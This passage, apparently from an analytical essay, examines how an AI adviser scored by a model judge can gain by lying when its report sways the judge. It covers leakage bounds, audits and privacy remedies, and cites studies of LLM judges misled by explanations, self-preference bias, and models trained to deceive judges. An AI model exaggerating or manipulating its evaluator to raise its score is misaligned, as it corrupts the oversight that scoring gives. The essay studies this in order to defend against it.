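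Leaving out an adviser's own report also helps when there are many advisers. In one of Della Penna's models, each adviser has a noisy signal about the same fact, and the majority view enters the public record. If payments depend only on that record and the eventual outcome, an adviser gains from honesty only when its report decides the majority. With signals that are right 70% of the time, its report does so in about 10% of cases with 11 advisers and about one in 77,000 with 101. If the company instead pays each adviser 1 for matching the majority of the others, an adviser gains an average of 0.32 from honesty with 11 advisers and almost 0.40 with 101. This is a form of peer prediction, so it still rewards an adviser for agreeing with the others even when that adviser knows something they don't.

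### How much a leak can cost

We measure leakage by comparing the label the hospital uses with a reference label, which is made as the hospital intended and without the adviser's report. The leakage, ε, is the greatest total variation distance between the distributions of the two labels, with the decision held fixed. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. For a yes-or-no label, it is the difference between the two probabilities of "yes". If a blinded panel would pass 50% of the patients on A and the hospital's judge passes 60%, the leakage is 0.1.

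Let L be the most that a change of label can change the payment for a given report. A leak of ε can then change any report's expected payment by at most Lε. In the worst case, it lowers the honest adviser's payment by Lε and raises a dishonest adviser's payment by Lε, so the advantage of honesty shrinks by at most

2Lε.

Suppose the patient gets A, which works with probability 0.5. Under the Brier score, L is 1, and reporting 0.2 instead of 0.5 normally lowers the adviser's expected score by 0.09. With a leakage of 0.1, the bound allows an honest report to lose up to 0.2, so it no longer guarantees that the lie scores worse. The lie still does score worse in this case. An honest report of 0.5 scores −0.25 whatever the label, while a report of 0.2 scores −0.28 on average even if the judge lowers the pass rate to 0.4.

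The adviser does better with a lie that the judge makes true. If a forecast of 0.6 persuades the judge to pass 60% of these patients, the adviser scores −0.24, a gain of 0.01. Della Penna uses this example to show that strict propriety stops protecting the hospital once a report can move its own label, and notes that the gain is only ε². But the gain is this small only because the true chance is one half. If the true chance is p, and the adviser can raise the pass rate to p + ε, it gains

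ε(2p − 1) + ε².

For a treatment that works 80% of the time, a leakage of 0.1 is worth 0.07, seven times as much.

Other payment rules can reach the bound. Suppose the hospital pays 1 if the adviser forecasts more than 0.5 and the judge passes the patient, or if the adviser forecasts 0.5 or less and the judge fails the patient. The true chance is again 0.5.

| Judge | Payment for an honest 0.5 | Payment for a report of 0.6 | Gain from lying |
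|---|---|---|---|
| Passes 50% of patients | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Passes 60%, but only after a forecast above 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Always passes 60% | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

Della Penna's abstract attributes half of the bound to manipulation and half to pandering to a biased judge. In the last row, though, the judge's bias alone accounts for the whole bound. The adviser has no influence over this label, and a Brier score would elicit an accurate forecast of it, 0.6. So the formal definition of leakage covers a judge's errors as well as a report's influence. If we count only the difference that the adviser's own reports can make to the label, the bound is L times that difference, without the factor of 2.

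Blinding the judge removes the report's influence on the verdict but not the bias. The hospital can measure the influence separately by running the judge twice on each of many cases, once with the real report and once with a report drawn at random from a fixed set, and comparing the verdicts. Della Penna proves that the leakage measured against such a substitute is at most twice the leakage measured against the best possible reference.

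### A swayed judge under the other schemes

The harm from a swayed judge depends on the scoring scheme. Suppose the doctor gives A, and the adviser can raise the pass rate by 0.1 by adding 0.1 to its forecast. It then gains:

| Scheme | True chance 0.5 | True chance 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Brier score plus 1 for each recovery | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Hudson's joint score, against an honest rival | 0.01 | 0.01 |
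| Boeken and colleagues' divergence estimate | 0 | 0 |

Payment by results performs worst, because the adviser earns more whenever the judge passes another patient. Under the joint score, the easier label helps the rival too, so the adviser gains only from the rival's error. The divergence estimate neither rewards nor discourages exaggeration, because an honest adviser gets the same score as one that makes its own exaggeration come true. Dividing scores by the chance of each treatment doesn't help either, and the average gain is the same as in the first row.

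Self-consistency doesn't protect the label from the adviser's influence. If the judge adopts the adviser's forecast as the chance of passing a patient, every forecast is a fixed point, and retraining leaves the adviser where it started. Hiding forecasts from doctors protects the label, but only if the judge doesn't see them before giving a verdict.

### How easily language models are swayed

In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed 14 models an image, a question and a proposed answer, and asked whether the answer was right. On average, the models rejected 42% of the wrong answers when they saw no explanation, but only 30% when the same answers came with a plausible one. One small model's rejection rate fell by almost 40 percentage points. If the verdict without the explanation is the reference, the leakage for an average judge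 is about 0.13.

The models also rejected fewer correct answers, so their overall accuracy fell by less than two points. A hospital that checked only accuracy could miss the problem. Two commercial models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers after reading the explanations, although Luna rejected fewer of them on a separate dataset.

Cai and colleagues found that arguments written with 41 persuasion techniques had no more effect on average than plain justifications. The marketplace company's official record leaves out unsupported persuasive language, but this result suggests that a sober summary of the provider's reasoning may sway a judge just as much. It is safer to keep the reasoning from the judge altogether.

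Newer judges are less biased in some respects. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) compared language models with typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer without writing any text. Rewriting the better of two answers in an emotional tone reduced a typical decision model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. The 2026 language models were less biased overall and hardly changed their verdicts when the answers swapped places. The decision models were biased despite being well calibrated, so a hospital couldn't rely on calibration when choosing a judge.

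Another concern is that the adviser and the judge may be the same model. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested judges on coding problems whose tests have definite results. Most judges were more likely to pass failing code if they had written it. On a benchmark of medical conversations, this kind of bias changed models' scores by up to 10 points. A majority vote among judges from five model families reduced the bias on a test of instruction-following but didn't remove it.

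Using a sibling of the adviser as the judge does not fully solve the problem. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) found that judges from four families of older open models gave answers from their own family 6.7 percentage points more support than other judges did, even though no judge assessed its own text.

Self-preference may be smaller than such figures suggest. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) repeated four earlier studies and replaced each judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. The judges often preferred that answer too, because they couldn't tell which answer was right. This uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference on average, though a smaller bias remained.

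What a judge is told about authorship may matter more than who the author is. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had ten models rate sets of story ingredients on a seven-point scale. Blind ratings showed no general self-preference after controlling for quality and leaving out two judges that put most of their ratings on two adjacent scores. But sets labelled as the judge's own averaged about 4.9, and those labelled as another model's about 4.5, regardless of who had chosen them. Removing the adviser's name from the file is therefore an easy precaution.

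These judges all assessed answers or creative choices, and none had to decide whether a forecast event had happened. It is much harder to persuade a judge that a death or a readmission didn't happen than that a patient is "feeling better". But training a model on a judge's scores can expose weaknesses that ordinary use wouldn't. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* that such models could learn to write answers that also deceived other, stronger judges.

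### Higher stakes, audits and privacy

An adviser may also have an outside interest in the decision. Let D be the most it could gain from that interest by lying, and m the score it would lose by lying if the label were clean. Della Penna shows that honesty is certain to pay if

m > D + 2Lε.

If the hospital multiplies all its payments by c, m and L grow by the same factor but D does not, so the condition becomes c(m − 2Lε) > D. Suppose a lie lowers the score by 0.09, L is 1, and the maker of B gains 0.3 from the lie. With a leakage of 0.02, the hospital can outweigh this gain by multiplying its payments by more than 6. With a leakage of 0.1, no multiplier satisfies the condition, because higher payments also increase the reward for swaying the judge. In the earlier example with the judge who always passes 60%, multiplying the payments by 10 raises the gain from lying from 0.2 to 2.

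This remedy fails even with a clean label if the outside interest grows with the hospital's payments, as it might for a supplier whose contract pays it a share of the budget.

The condition also has to hold for each lie separately. Reporting 0.51 instead of 0.5 worsens the expected Brier score by only 0.0001, so almost any leakage removes the guarantee against that lie. A hospital that accepts any forecast between 0 and 1 can therefore use the bound to rule out large lies but not small ones.

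Audits reduce the leakage directly. Suppose the hospital uses the model's verdict for most patients but sends a random share, q, to a blinded panel and scores the adviser on the panel's verdict instead. The leakage falls to (1 − q)ε. To guarantee that the adviser can't gain from the lie that loses it 0.09 when the leakage is 0.1 and there is no outside interest, the hospital has to audit more than 55% of patients. If a model's verdict costs $1 and a panel's costs $100, the average cost is about $55 per patient. The choice of patients to audit must not depend on the report, or the adviser could lie only in cases the panel is unlikely to see.

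Della Penna calls integrity a threshold good because an audit rate below the requirement gives no guarantee. That is true in the worst case, but smaller improvements can still help. Under the Brier score with a true chance of one half, reducing the leakage from 0.2 to 0.1 lowers the best exaggerated report from 0.7 to 0.6 and the gain from exaggerating from 0.04 to 0.01.

Testing a judge can reveal leakage but can't prove that the leakage is small, since some untested wording might still influence the verdict. Differential privacy can provide that proof by limiting how much changing one input can change the probability of any output. If changing the report can multiply the probability of any verdict by at most e^δ, the leakage relative to a judge given a fixed blank report is at most 1 − e^(−δ). For δ = 0.1, that is about 0.095.

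This guarantee also covers judges that combine several checks. Two checks might each pass half the time whatever the adviser reports, but agree after an honest report and disagree after a lie. Testing each check separately would not reveal the report's influence, but a privacy limit on each check, given the results of the earlier ones, rules out this pattern.

Adding noise is one way to obtain the guarantee, but it has to be added in the right place. Suppose the hospital reverses a quarter of the final verdicts at random and asks the adviser to forecast the noisy verdict. Under the Brier score, the gain from swaying the judge and the penalty for a false forecast both fall to a quarter of their former size. The noise weakens the evidence of recovery as much as it weakens the report's influence, and any outside interest the adviser has now counts for more relative to the score. Keeping the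 report out of the judge's file reduces its influence without weakening the evidence.

Some mechanisms allow participants a small influence on the outcome because the participants have to supply the evidence. *Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) proposes a market where traders bet on questions such as which of two AI models is better at a task, and also submit test questions. After a set number of test questions, the market picks the winning model at random, with odds that favour the one with more correct answers. A language model checks the test questions, and traders can stake money to dispute its verdicts.

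Suppose two models answer 60 and 50 of 100 questions correctly. With one setting of the odds, the better model wins 73% of the time, and a trader who withholds a single question can shift that by up to about 4 percentage points. A setting ten times less sensitive reduces the shift to half a point, but the better model then wins only 52% of the time. Hossain and colleagues prove that honest betting and full disclosure are always close to the best strategy, but reducing the effect of withholding also makes the market less likely to pick the better model.

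### Whether the routes are interchangeable

When the judge is blinded, the report still influences which treatment is chosen. Della Penna leaves that problem to the routes in the earlier sections and calls them "interchangeable modules" for building an action-neutral or action-complete label. We can test this by checking how much the lie about A changes the chance of a success label when the judge is perfectly blinded.

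A's tissue test is positive with probability 0.5 whatever the adviser reports, so proxies fit the description. Della Penna cites two papers by Wang and Pfeiffer for this route, but only the 2023 paper concerns proxies. The 2021 paper, *Securities Based Decision Markets*, is about randomised markets.

With a 5% random draw, the lie lowers the chance of recovery from 0.4875 to 0.2625, so the report still strongly affects the observed result. Randomisation works like an action-complete label only if the hospital also divides the score by the probability of the treatment the patient received.

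Payment by results and Hudson's joint score change the adviser's incentive, but they don't stop the report from influencing the label. A report that gets B chosen still halves the chance of recovery. Boutilier's compensation rule doesn't create a neutral label either, because the rain was already neutral.

If a hospital scores the adviser on tissue tests, it can replace the Brier score with the logarithmic score, or change how the doctor uses the forecasts, and honest forecasts will still give the adviser its best expected score. If the hospital instead relies on the joint score and then goes back to the plain Brier score, the adviser will again gain 0.0625 by lying about A.

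Elsewhere in the paper, Della Penna more accurately describes compensation and joint scores as ways to increase the reward for honesty or reduce the effect of an outside interest. That is enough for the leakage bound, which starts from whatever advantage honesty has with a clean label, regardless of which method produced it.

Fixed points don't fit even this looser description. In the bank-run example, the newspaper's adviser scores 0.036 better by falsely announcing that a run is certain than by honestly forecasting a probability of 0.1, even when everyone agrees whether the run took place. Even a perfectly blinded judge therefore has no advantage that would remove the incentive to lie.
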